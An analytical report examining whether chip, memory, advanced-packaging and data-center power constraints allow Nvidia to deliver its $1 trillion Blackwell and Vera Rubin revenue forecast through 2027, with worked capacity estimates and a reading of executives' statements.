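# Supply constraints on Nvidia's $1 trillion forecast for Blackwell and Vera Rubin

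## The hardware and the steps from wafer to working data center

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run a large share of the world's AI systems. It owns no chip factories, so TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (contract chipmaker), makes its chips. Other firms supply the memory, and contract manufacturers build the finished machines. On 16 March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, forecast at least $1 trillion of business through 2027 from two generations of hardware, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and said Nvidia would fall short of demand. How much it can deliver depends on every firm in this supply chain and on whether its customers have data center space with power for the machines.

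The Blackwell generation made up most of Nvidia's data-center sales in 2025 and 2026. It includes Blackwell Ultra, a later version with more memory. Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, pairs a GPU called Rubin with a general-purpose processor (CPU) called Vera. Production shipments of Vera Rubin began in August 2026.

### What a package and a rack contain

What Nvidia sells as one GPU is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies, mounted close together under one lid. Blackwell Ultra and Rubin each have two large dies that software treats as a single processor. Each of these large dies is roughly 850 square millimeters, about the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure.

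Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the two dies and feed them data. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes two additional small dies that handle Rubin's connections to other chips. That makes 12 pieces of silicon per package, which matches Nvidia's count. They all sit on a substrate, a multilayer board that carries power and signals between the package and the rest of the system.

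Most Blackwell GPUs go into a liquid-cooled rack called the NVL72. Switch chips and about 5,000 copper cables at the back of the rack connect its 72 GPU packages so that they work as one machine. The Vera Rubin version has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine switch trays, each with four switch chips.

| | Blackwell Ultra | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies per GPU package | 2 | 2 |
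| TSMC process | 4NP (5-nanometer family) | 3-nanometer family |
| Transistors per GPU | 208 billion | 336 billion |
| Memory per GPU | 288 GB of HBM3E | 288 GB of HBM4 |
| GPU packages per NVL72 rack | 72 | 72 |
| CPUs per rack | 36 (Grace) | 36 (Vera) |
| Switch chips per rack | 18 | 36 |
| Power per rack | 120–140 kW | 180–220 kW |

Rubin's HBM4 memory holds no more than the previous generation did in Blackwell Ultra, but it is far faster. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet gave 22 terabytes per second for each Rubin GPU, against 8 for Blackwell. The product page now lists 19.2 for Rubin. Chu and colleagues had expected a reduction like this in February, because the memory makers were struggling to reach the speed Nvidia wanted.

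Nvidia has also changed how it counts units, which affects comparisons between figures from different dates. In 2025 it counted dies, so it called the Vera Rubin rack the NVL144. In late December it went back to counting packages and renamed the same rack the NVL72.

### One unit, step by step

A GPU starts as a blank silicon disc, or wafer, 300 millimeters across. TSMC builds up the circuits layer by layer, which takes something like three months for its most advanced processes. A standard estimate of how many chips fit on a wafer is

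N ≈ π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one chip. The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of the chip. The second subtracts the partial chips lost around the rim; it is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square chip. For a chip of 800 square millimeters, close to the size of Nvidia's, the first term is about 88 and the second about 24. That leaves 64 whole dies, enough for 32 GPUs. A chip of 100 square millimeters has an eighth of the area, yet about 640 of them fit on the same wafer, ten times as many, because small chips waste less of the rim. (The formula leaves out the narrow lanes where the saw cuts, so the true numbers are a little lower.)

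Yield is the share of units entering a step that come out usable. Large dies have lower yields because each has more area where a defect can land. If 70 percent of the 64 dies in the example passed their tests, the wafer would supply 22 GPUs instead of 32. Designers include spares so that some defective dies can still be used. The Vera CPU has 91 cores on the die, but Nvidia sells it as an 88-core part, so a die with up to three bad cores is still good.

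Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the memory. These firms make DRAM (ordinary computer memory) on their own wafers, then stack 12 thin dies and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. Each GPU uses eight stacks, or 96 memory dies, not counting the base layer of each stack.

Advanced packaging combines the GPU dies with the memory stacks. TSMC's method, CoWoS, joins them side by side on one connecting layer and then mounts the assembly on the substrate. TSMC does much of this work itself, and Nvidia also uses two specialist packaging firms, Amkor and SPIL. Nvidia's substrate suppliers include Kinsus of Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea. Rubin's package is large enough to warp, so it gets a stiffening frame as well as a lid. The finished package then goes through a final test. A failure is expensive because the good dies and memory usually go to scrap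 with the bad part.

The most useful figures on how long these steps take come from *AI Chip Components*, a dataset in which the research group Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's chipmaking capacity each AI chip designer uses. Epoch AI assumes about 10 weeks from a finished wafer to the sale of the GPU, with a range of 8 to 14, not counting the months the wafer spends in the fab. Testing and cutting the wafer takes 1 to 4 of those weeks. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about 8, with a range of 6 to 10, and the memory has to be on hand when packaging starts. These are modelling assumptions, and Epoch AI notes that real timelines vary by chip and by quarter.

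Finished packages go to electronics manufacturers, mainly Wistron and Foxconn, which solder them onto boards. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then build the boards into compute trays, which they and other server makers fit into racks.

Blackwell's trays were slow to build because workers had to thread delicate cables through a crowded box, and a scratched cable could fail. Rubin's trays have no internal cables. Huang said this cuts assembly from two hours to five minutes per tray, which would be 24 times faster; Nvidia claimed 18 times in its June datasheet. In his March keynote (Nvidia, 2026), Huang said the time "to install" fell from two days to two hours. That is probably the same claim for a whole rack, since 18 trays take 36 hours at two hours each and an hour and a half at five minutes each. If so, the claim is more about work in the factory than at the customer's site.

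In the last step, the customer provides a building with a liquid-cooling loop and an electricity supply for the racks. The industry calls the empty but powered site "land, power and shell". A thousand Vera Rubin racks draw 180 to 220 megawatts, about what a small city uses. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or about 555 racks. That works out at 180 kilowatts per rack, the bottom of the range, with nothing left for cooling. The figure also depends on power-management software that Nvidia says lets operators fit up to 40 percent more GPUs into the same supply.

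Installing and connecting a rack is quick if the data hall is ready, but the wait can last years if it is not.

Adding capacity also takes far longer than moving one unit through the chain. Under an agreement Nvidia announced in November 2026, Kinsus is to begin production on new substrate lines in the second half of 2027 and aims to have the additional capacity in the third quarter of 2028. At TSMC the obstacle is cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor that must be in place before machines can be installed. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecast in March that TSMC would be unable to add enough cleanroom space to meet demand for two years.

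### Why the tightest step sets the output

A finished GPU needs both a processor chip and memory stacks, so the step that can support the fewest finished GPUs limits total output, and spare capacity at other steps doesn't increase it. The steps are comparable only when their capacities are measured in finished GPUs. For example, at eight memory stacks per GPU, 7,200 stacks a week are enough for 900 GPUs a week.

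The numbers below are invented. Each row gives the number of GPUs per week that a step could support.

| Step | At the start | After more packaging | After more powered space too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Memory | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Packaging | 700 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Substrates | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Rack assembly | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Powered space | 850 | 850 | 1,000 |
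| **GPUs shipped** | 700 | 900 | 900 |
| **GPUs installed** | 700 | 850 | 900 |

At first, packaging limits shipments to 700 GPUs a week. The packaging firm then expands its capacity by half, to 1,050, but shipments rise only to 900 because memory is now the limit. Customers can power just 850 of those, so 50 GPUs a week go into storage. Customers next add room for 150 more a week but get only 50 more running. In this example, memory was always going to be the next shortage, even though nothing went wrong with its supply, but nobody could see that while the packaging shortage was worse.

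Suppliers plan capacity around expected shortages at other steps. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it cannot make, so it sizes its packaging capacity to its expected wafer output. A step may therefore appear to have enough capacity only because its owner planned for a shortage elsewhere.

In practice, the rule does not hold strictly. A step can outpace its suppliers for a while by drawing on inventory. Blackwell and Rubin also use different TSMC processes, so a shortage of 3-nanometer wafers limits Rubin without reducing the supply of Blackwell dies, although both generations need CoWoS.

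### Orders, shipments, revenue and installed machines

Orders, shipments, revenue and installed capacity are different quantities, though news reports often treat them as one. An order is a customer's commitment to buy, and it may come a year or more before delivery. A shipment is hardware leaving Nvidia or one of its manufacturers. Nvidia books revenue when control of the goods passes to the buyer, which is often another manufacturer. Chu and colleagues describe how, in the Blackwell generation, many firms bought boards from Nvidia, built them into trays and sold the trays to their own clients. Nvidia can therefore record a sale before the rack exists. Installed capacity, meaning the machines running in a powered data center, comes last and does not appear in Nvidia's accounts.

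Production and sales can also differ. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, by Epoch AI's breakdown: $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of half-finished goods and $8.8 billion of finished goods. Accounting rules value this inventory at what it cost to make, so it would sell for much more. Some of it was unsold for reasons other than production limits. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s, an older GPU, in stock at the end of 2025, probably to sell to Chinese customers once exports were approved.

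Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday of January and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2027 runs from 26 January 2026 to 31 January 2027, and fiscal 2028, which nearly matches calendar 2027, runs to 30 January 2028. The quarters end in late April, July, October and January. When Nvidia wrote in November 2026 that Vera Rubin racks had begun volume shipments "in the third quarter", it meant the three months to late October.

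If the $1 trillion forecast covers sales through the end of 2027, Epoch AI's lead times imply rough production deadlines. For a GPU to be sold on the last day of that year, TSMC must start its wafer by about late July and finish it by about 22 October. The GPU and its memory must enter packaging about two weeks later, by early November. New wafer capacity that opens after the summer of 2027 would be too late to add to those sales.

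## The $1 trillion forecast and the remark about being short, October 2025 to March 2026

The $1 trillion forecast extended an earlier one of $500 billion. On 28 October 2025, at Nvidia's GTC conference in Washington, Huang said that Blackwell and Rubin were on track to bring in that amount through 2026. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Downplays AI Bubble Fears as He Enlists New Partners* (2025) reported his remarks the same day.

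CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) gave the basis for the number. Nvidia expected to sell 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026 and had already shipped six million of them. The forecast excluded China, where US export controls had halted Nvidia's sales of high-end GPUs. Nvidia was still counting each die as a GPU, so 20 million GPUs probably means about 10 million packages, at roughly $50,000 per package including a share of everything else in the rack.

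Huang mistakenly said on stage that the $500 billion would arrive over the next five quarters, and Nvidia's finance team had to correct him. Zuhair (2025) reports in *NVIDIA's CEO "Misspoke" About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin* that the figure covered all shipments in 2025 and 2026, including those already made, and that it included networking equipment. Zuhair put the amount still to come at $307 billion. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that Nvidia had already shipped 30 percent, which would leave $350 billion.

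The higher number is the better one. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), on 19 November, Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked whether $150 billion had shipped and $350 billion remained. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that was correct and gave the period as "from the start of this year through the end of calendar year 2026". That start date leaves out most of the $11 billion Nvidia earned from Blackwell in its first three months on sale, around the end of 2024.

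Kress expected the total to rise. An agreement with Saudi Arabia, announced that day, covered 400,000 to 600,000 more GPUs over three years, and the AI developer Anthropic had just agreed to use Nvidia's hardware for the first time.

### The bottleneck question in November 2025

Two analysts on the November call asked Huang about the limits on Nvidia's growth. C.J. Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald asked whether supply could catch up with demand within 12 to 18 months. Huang said Nvidia and its suppliers had planned well for a big year. He then talked at length about demand but did not give a date by which supply would catch up.

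Timothy Arcuri of UBS asked what the biggest bottleneck was, suggesting power, financing, memory or foundry capacity. Huang would not choose one and said, "These are all issues and they're all constraints," explaining that nothing could be easy at Nvidia's size and rate of growth.

Huang said in November that Nvidia had better visibility and control over its suppliers, and that he was "quite confident" about them. About land, power, shell and financing, he said only that Nvidia had found many partners and that the problems were hard but solvable. He did not discuss memory or foundry capacity separately, although Arcuri had named both. So he was treating chip supply as the smaller worry, at least in front of investors.

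### What Huang meant by "short"

Huang gave the new forecast on 16 March 2026, a little over 50 minutes into his keynote at GTC in San Jose. He first recalled the earlier $500 billion figure, which he described as "very high confidence demand and purchase orders" and misdated to the previous spring. He then said he now saw at least $1 trillion through 2027, and asked whether that made any sense. According to Nvidia's transcript, he continued, "In fact, we are going to be short ..."

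The context of Huang's remark about being short suggests he meant that $1 trillion is too low an estimate of demand, though taken alone the remark sounds like a warning that Nvidia will not have enough chips. He had just asked whether $1 trillion was a sensible number, and "much higher than that" has to mean higher than $1 trillion. The reasons he then gave were also about demand. Nvidia had worked on making its systems good at running AI models as well as training them, Anthropic and Meta had chosen its hardware, and open models had spread widely. He did not mention wafers, memory or packaging.

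Huang's other remarks that week fit the same interpretation. In *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), which the technology newsletter Stratechery conducted as soon as he left the stage, the interviewer asked whether power or chip factories were the real limit in 2026. "I think it's probably close on everything," Huang said. "You couldn't double anything, really." The interviewer suggested that chip supply had become tighter than power, but Huang didn't address this. He said that Nvidia's supply chain could support everything he saw coming, and that he most wanted land, power and data center buildings to be ready faster.

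The next morning he told CNBC (2026) that Nvidia prepares its partners so it can support "a trillion dollars' worth of Blackwell and Rubin". He also met financial analysts that day. According to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Conference*, a machine-written summary of the meeting, he said Nvidia could take and ship extra orders quickly because it builds inventory ahead of time.

All of this is consistent if Nvidia's supply lies somewhere between the forecast and the demand:

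$1 trillion ≤ what Nvidia can supply < what customers want to buy

In that case Nvidia would reach its forecast and still leave customers waiting. Huang therefore most likely meant that demand exceeds $1 trillion and supply can't grow enough to meet all of it, not that a lack of chips would make Nvidia miss the forecast.

On 20 May, he said more plainly than he had at any point in March that Nvidia would lack hardware. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), he said he expected the company to be "supply constrained throughout the entire life of Vera Rubin". He offered this as his "sense", in an aside while answering a question about the uses of the Vera CPU.

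### What the $1 trillion covers

Some coverage treated the new forecast as a doubling. Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026) reported on the day of the keynote that Huang saw twice the demand he had projected in Washington. In his Fortune newsletter, *The day tech stood still to watch the Jensen Huang show*, Oreskovic (2026) correctly noted from the chart on stage that both projections started in 2025. Nvidia's (2026) live coverage of the keynote gave the period as 2025 through 2027, and Kress used the same dates in May. The March forecast therefore added $500 billion and one year to the October figure. At least $150 billion of the $1 trillion had already shipped when Huang gave the October forecast.

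A rough split by year gives the growth this implies. Morningstar's *Nvidia*, an analyst note on the October forecast, estimated that the forecast meant about $300 billion of data-center revenue in calendar 2026, which leaves about $200 billion for 2025. If the 2026 estimate still held, the new forecast would imply $500 billion for 2027, two-thirds more than the year before. But Kress had already said that the figure through 2026 would grow. If 2026 came in at $350 billion, for example, $1 trillion would leave $450 billion for 2027, an increase of 29 percent.

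This may explain the muted reaction. Constellation Research wrote that Wall Street saw the projection as weaker growth than expected, because Huang had extended the period through 2027. When Huang appeared on CNBC the next morning, Nvidia's shares were down 30 cents, and the host, Jim Cramer, said people "got a little trapped by the 500 billion to a trillion". Huang replied that $1 trillion was only what he could see so far and that 21 months of new orders were still to come.

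#### Orders or revenue

News reports also differed on what the $1 trillion was. Constellation Research called it orders, Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) called it revenue, and Reuters' *Nvidia bets on AI inference as chip revenue opportunity hits $1 trillion* (2026) called it a "revenue opportunity".

Huang described the $1 trillion figure most fully at the meeting with analysts, where he spoke of "high confidence, strong visibility, demand forecast, purchase orders of $1 trillion plus". The figure is therefore a revenue forecast, based partly on orders customers have placed and partly on orders Nvidia expects from them. He did not say how large each part was.

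On the May call, Kress made clear that Nvidia meant revenue. She said the company had "full confidence" in $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin revenue from 2025 through calendar 2027, and she linked that confidence to its work with suppliers. The amount had not changed since March, though she did not repeat Huang's "at least".

#### Which products count

On 17 March Huang told reporters that the total was "likely to be larger than $1 trillion" by the end of 2027. Nellis and Cherney (2026), in *Nvidia sales opportunity for Blackwell, Rubin chips more than $1 trillion*, their report for Reuters, listed what the estimate leaves out:

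- Nvidia's CPUs
- its range of networking chips
- chips that use technology from Groq, a startup whose designs Nvidia licensed in December 2025
- Rubin Ultra, a later variant of Rubin

Huang also told analysts that the forecast excluded Feynman, the generation after Rubin. He described the CPU exclusion more narrowly, as Vera chips sold on their own, so the Vera CPUs inside Vera Rubin racks presumably count toward the forecast. He said he had limited the forecast to Blackwell and Rubin so that people could compare it with his earlier $500 billion figure. Nvidia had not been selling Groq-based chips or standalone CPUs when he gave that figure.

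Some of the excluded products could bring in a lot of money, which should not count when checking whether Nvidia has reached $1 trillion. In May, Nvidia expected nearly $20 billion of CPU revenue that year, and Huang confirmed that this meant standalone CPUs. The prospects for Groq-based hardware are less clear. According to MarketBeat, Huang told analysts in March that customers might add it to about a quarter of their workloads, which would raise their spending on computing by about 25 percent. In May he called it a niche product and said its present share was "a lot less than 20%".

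It is harder to tell whether the forecast includes networking, and the answer makes a large difference. Nellis and Cherney reported that it does not, and Huang told CNBC that networking was among the things Nvidia sells "in addition". But Nvidia had said in 2025 that the $500 billion figure included networking, and Huang said he had kept to the same basis for the $1 trillion forecast.

The November accounts support counting networking in the $500 billion. Kress said that in the quarter to late October 2025, Nvidia had shipped $50 billion toward that total. Data-center revenue that quarter was $51 billion, including $8.2 billion from networking and about $2 billion from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. Subtracting Hopper leaves about $49 billion, which is close to Kress's figure, but subtracting networking as well leaves only about $41 billion.

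The $1 trillion therefore probably includes most networking equipment, and Huang may have been thinking of products that customers buy separately from Blackwell and Rubin systems. In the quarter to late April 2026, networking brought in $15 billion of Nvidia's $75 billion in data-center revenue, or a fifth. At that share, leaving networking out would reduce a $1 trillion total by about $200 billion.

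China is a smaller uncertainty. The $500 billion figure excluded it, and in May Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-center processors in China in its outlook for the next quarter. The US government had approved licenses for the older H200, but Nvidia had not yet earned anything from them and did not know whether China would allow the imports.

### Whether Nvidia gains from announcing a shortage

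A company that sells GPUs has good reasons to say they are scarce. Customers who fear a shortage order earlier and bargain less. Investors take scarcity as a sign of strong demand. Suppliers are more willing to build factories if they believe the orders will come. Huang told CNBC that he gave the number partly so that Nvidia's partners would know where the company was heading. Customers who expect a shortage may also order more than they need, which could inflate the forecast because it rests partly on their orders.

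Stratechery's interviewer asked Huang whether Nvidia was the biggest beneficiary of scarcity. The interviewer suggested that when power is scarce, buyers want the most efficient chip, and when factory capacity is scarce, the company that reserved it early wins. Huang did not deny this, and said that Nvidia was the largest company in the field and had planned well.

On the other hand, he told analysts that week that new orders could ship quickly from inventory, which gives customers less reason to rush. This suggests he wasn't only trying to create urgency, though the answer would also reassure investors, who were its audience.

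In the keynote, he said that demand for computing had increased a millionfold in two years. He got this figure by multiplying a 10,000-fold increase in the computing that AI work requires by a 100-fold increase in use. Both are very round numbers, and he called the result a "feeling". His evidence from rental prices was stronger. He said that spot prices, which customers pay for GPUs without a long contract, were "skyrocketing", and that Ampere GPUs, which Nvidia first shipped about six years earlier, had become more expensive to rent.

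He gave no figures for either, but in May Kress said that rental prices had risen 20 percent since the start of the year for the H100, a Hopper GPU, and nearly 15 percent for the A100, an Ampere GPU.

These rent increases are better evidence of scarcity than Huang's statements or Nvidia's orders. Cloud companies and their customers agree on the rents, and old chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. If a six-year-old GPU becomes more expensive to rent while Nvidia is shipping record amounts of new hardware, customers are evidently not getting all the computing power they want.

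Both percentages come from Nvidia, and Kress did not name a source for them. Nvidia also has an interest in high rents because, as she told investors, the market for renting its hardware helps customers finance new data centers.

A bigger problem is that GPU renters pay for machines that are already installed and running, so a shortage of powered buildings would raise rents just as a shortage of chips would. The rent increases therefore can't show which was scarce. They also cover only the first months of 2026, and most of the $1 trillion depends on what customers buy after that.

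## Advanced packaging, the shortage that came first

Packaging was the first step in Nvidia's supply chain to run seriously short in the AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Analysts estimate that TSMC's packaging capacity grew roughly ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026. Even so, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that a lack of packaging was limiting his customers' growth.

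### How CoWoS joins the dies and the memory

CoWoS is short for "chip on wafer on substrate". A GPU exchanges data with its memory over thousands of very short wires. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, twice as many as the HBM3E stacks in Blackwell Ultra. The wiring in a substrate is too coarse for this, so TSMC puts a layer with much finer wiring, the interposer, between the chips and the substrate. The work goes in this order:

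1. TSMC builds a batch of interposers on a 300-millimeter wafer, with layers of copper wiring and vertical connections that lead to the underside.
2. Machines place GPU dies and memory stacks face down on each interposer, and heat melts the microscopic solder bumps that join them to the wiring.
3. Resin fills the gaps under and between the chips. A grinder then levels the top so that the chips can pass their heat to a cooler.
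4. TSMC exposes the vertical connections on the underside, adds larger solder bumps and saws the wafer into separate modules.
5. Each module goes onto a substrate for final assembly and testing.

Analysts measure packaging capacity in interposer wafers per month. Nvidia needs more of these than of the separate wafers that carry GPU dies. An interposer wafer with room for 16 Blackwell GPUs takes 32 dies, while a GPU wafer with 64 dies and a 70 percent yield supplies about 44.

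The Hopper generation used the original version of the process, CoWoS-S, in which the interposer is a single piece of silicon. Larger interposers are harder to make because TSMC has to print them in several exposures that line up exactly, and because a wide, thin sheet of silicon bends and cracks easily.

Blackwell needs a much larger interposer than Hopper, so Nvidia moved to a variant, CoWoS-L. Most of a CoWoS-L interposer is resin with coarser copper wiring. It has silicon bridges only where two chips meet and need the finest connections. The bridges are easy to make because they are small, and the interposer can grow without becoming one huge piece of silicon.

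The drawback is that silicon, resin and copper expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp the package. TSMC seems to have this under control. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, an article in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES (Chen, May 2026), implies that fewer than one package in 50 fails at this stage.

### Why larger packages use up capacity

A Blackwell interposer has to hold two dies of about 850 square millimeters and eight memory stacks of roughly 115 each. That comes to about 2,600 square millimeters, or perhaps 2,800 with the gaps between them. The chips-per-wafer formula then gives

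N ≈ π(150)²/2,800 − π(300)/√(2 × 2,800) ≈ 25.2 − 12.6 ≈ 12.6

so 12 whole interposers, with half of the wafer's area lost at the rim. The formula is too pessimistic for pieces this big. If the interposers are squares 53 millimeters on a side, a regular grid of 16 fits on the wafer with 3 millimeters to spare at the edge.

The table repeats both counts for a smaller and a larger interposer. The areas are estimates from the sizes of the parts.

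| Interposer | Area (mm²) | Formula | Square grid | GPU dies per wafer (grid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper: one die, six memory positions | 1,600 | 27 | 32 | 32 |
| Blackwell: two dies, eight stacks | 2,800 | 12 | 16 | 32 |
| Four times the largest printable area | 3,400 | 9 | 12 | 24 |

Blackwell halved the number of packages per wafer, but each package has two GPU dies, so a wafer still carries about as much computing silicon as before. Any further growth in package size reduces that amount. Rubin is probably closer to the bottom row, because its package has two additional small dies and its HBM4 stacks are larger than HBM3E stacks. If so, Nvidia needs a third more packaging wafers to make the same number of GPUs.

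Packages will keep growing. 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language report on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, says the company was mass-producing packages five times the largest area that can be printed in one exposure and developing versions nine and 14 times that area. Only about five squares of the nine-times size would fit on a round wafer, so TSMC is working on CoPoS, a process that uses rectangular panels instead. In July Wei said that a cheaper alternative to CoWoS, probably CoPoS, was about a year from production, which is too late to matter much for GPUs sold in 2027.

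### How packaging became the known limit

When orders for Hopper GPUs surged in 2023, TSMC had little CoWoS capacity because few products had needed it. Epoch AI, drawing on figures from SemiWiki and TrendForce, puts the total at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of that year. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that the shortage was in CoWoS, not the chips themselves, and that he expected it to ease in about a year and a half.

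Capacity more than doubled in 2024, but demand grew too. That year, the hardware news site Wccftech reported that TSMC could make 36,000 wafers a month and still couldn't meet demand, and that no competitor could copy the process well enough to take the excess orders. TSMC reportedly aimed for 90,000 a month by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it reached 65,000 to 75,000.

Epoch AI also found that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year. The percentages alone don't prove this, because AI chip designers would use most of the CoWoS capacity even in a glut, as few others want it. They do show that the designers could get more wafers by outbidding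 phone and PC makers, while for packaging they could mostly only outbid each other.

In June 2025, DIGITIMES judged a CoWoS shortage in 2026 fairly unlikely. It expected export restrictions to cut sales of AI chips to China sharply, and it saw Nvidia's orders weakening. It forecast worldwide capacity of 1.3 million wafers in 2026, including similar processes at other firms.

Supply seems to have been close to that. If TSMC's capacity rose from 70,000 wafers a month to 130,000 over the year, TSMC alone could have processed about 1.2 million. DIGITIMES was therefore wrong mainly about demand, which is a reason for caution about the newer forecasts that the packaging shortage will ease in 2027.

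### TSMC's capacity and Nvidia's share

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. The company's clearest statement came from Wei in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026): "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He said TSMC was working hard to narrow the gap but did not say how large it was.

TSMC also said on the call that it would spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026. Of this, 10 to 20 percent, or $6 billion to $13 billion, would go to packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items. Wei would not give a separate figure for packaging, because TSMC moves money to whichever step is short of capacity. Testing machines had also become scarce, so some of the packaging money was going to them.

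The monthly capacity figures all come from analysts and the trade press:

- TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, relayed an estimate from Taiwan's *Economic Daily News* in June. It put TSMC at 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026.
- AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a September summary of a Taiwanese report, gave 130,000 by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028.
- Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, passed on market talk in July of at least that many wafers a month.

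| Date | Wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | TrendForce |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

These estimates are roughly consistent. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, a blog post, gives a growth rate of 80 percent a year through 2027. At that rate, 70,000 at the end of 2025 would become 126,000 a year later and 227,000 at the end of 2027. The agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, since analysts often talk to the same equipment suppliers and read each other's work.

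TSMC has grown this quickly partly by reusing old buildings. Borecraft expects one packaging plant, a former liquid-crystal display factory, to exceed 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026, nearly a third of the total.

New equipment takes longer to get than it used to. In July, Chen wrote that lead times were at least seven to nine months and that TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its orders among equipment makers. A GPU has to enter packaging by early November 2027 to count as a sale that year, so TSMC could order machines as late as about February 2027, though it would need to have them running almost as soon as they arrived.

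Analysts most often put Nvidia's share of CoWoS at around 60 percent. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia and Apple were still the dominant users of TSMC's advanced chipmaking and packaging in September 2026. But Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share to fall in 2027 as AMD needs more packaging for processors that run AI agents, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026).

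A smaller share need not mean fewer GPUs. Sixty percent of 130,000 wafers is 78,000 a month, and 50 percent of 200,000 is 100,000.

### Outside packagers and plants in Arizona

*TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, by Chen (2026), reported in July that Nvidia and other chip designers that could not get enough packaging from TSMC were turning to outside assembly and testing companies. According to the estimate relayed by TrendForce, these companies would add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, bringing the industry total close to 200,000. That capacity is for all customers, and some of it may not suit Nvidia's largest packages.

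Nvidia's own agreements with outside packagers will mostly add capacity later. Its November 2026 announcement gives only one date for additional packaging capacity at SPIL in Taiwan, mid-2029. Some lines may open earlier, but Nvidia has not said so. The new SPIL lines will cover the whole process, including making interposers, so they could eventually take over work that TSMC does now.

Nvidia also has agreements with Amkor, worth nearly $3 billion and partly prepaid, for more capacity in Arizona and South Korea. Nvidia gave no start date for either. When Amkor broke ground on its Arizona campus in October 2025, it planned to start production in early 2028, just too late for the $1 trillion forecast. The South Korean capacity could come sooner because Amkor already has factories there.

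TSMC also plans packaging plants in Arizona. In July 2026 it added $100 billion to its investment in the state, for both chip and packaging factories. Wei told an analyst that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule. AsiaAI.FYI points out that wafers made in Arizona may still have to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging.

More help could come in 2027 from the suppliers in Nvidia's earlier announcement, in October. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) put the arrival of the additional supply between 2027 and 2028. The additional supply includes a doubling of testing capacity from 2026 to 2027, which should ease the shortage of testers that Wei described.

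Intel's EMIB-T packaging could help Nvidia even if Nvidia never uses it, because every customer that moves to it from CoWoS frees capacity at TSMC for others. EMIB-T puts silicon bridges inside the substrate and needs no large interposer.

### From packaging wafers to GPUs

The capacity expected at the end of 2026 can serve as an example of what these numbers mean for Nvidia. Suppose that TSMC runs at 130,000 wafers a month for a year, that Nvidia gets 60 percent, that 12 Rubin packages fit on a wafer and that 98 percent of them work:

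130,000 × 12 months × 0.60 × 12 packages × 0.98 ≈ 11 million GPU packages a year

The result is 9.2 million at a 50 percent share. It rises to 14.7 million with a 60 percent share and 16 Blackwell packages per wafer.

All of these estimates are probably too high, because the same method gives too high a figure for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 580,000 to 625,000 packaging wafers were available for chips sold that year. If Nvidia used 60 percent of 600,000 wafers and got 16 packages from each, it would have had about 5.8 million packages. Nvidia had shipped about three million Blackwell packages by late October 2025 and was selling roughly a million a quarter, so the true number for the year was perhaps 3.7 million, about two-thirds of the estimate. Hopper GPUs and unsold inventory explain some of the gap. Nvidia's share may also have been lower, and packaging lines that are still starting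 up produce below their full rate.

Reducing the 11 million by the same proportion leaves a little over seven million packages. Nvidia's October 2025 forecast implied $50,000 of revenue per package, so these would bring in about $365 billion. Nvidia would need roughly $450 billion to $500 billion in 2027 to meet the $1 trillion forecast, so the capacity TSMC had at the end of 2026 would not be enough at Blackwell's prices.

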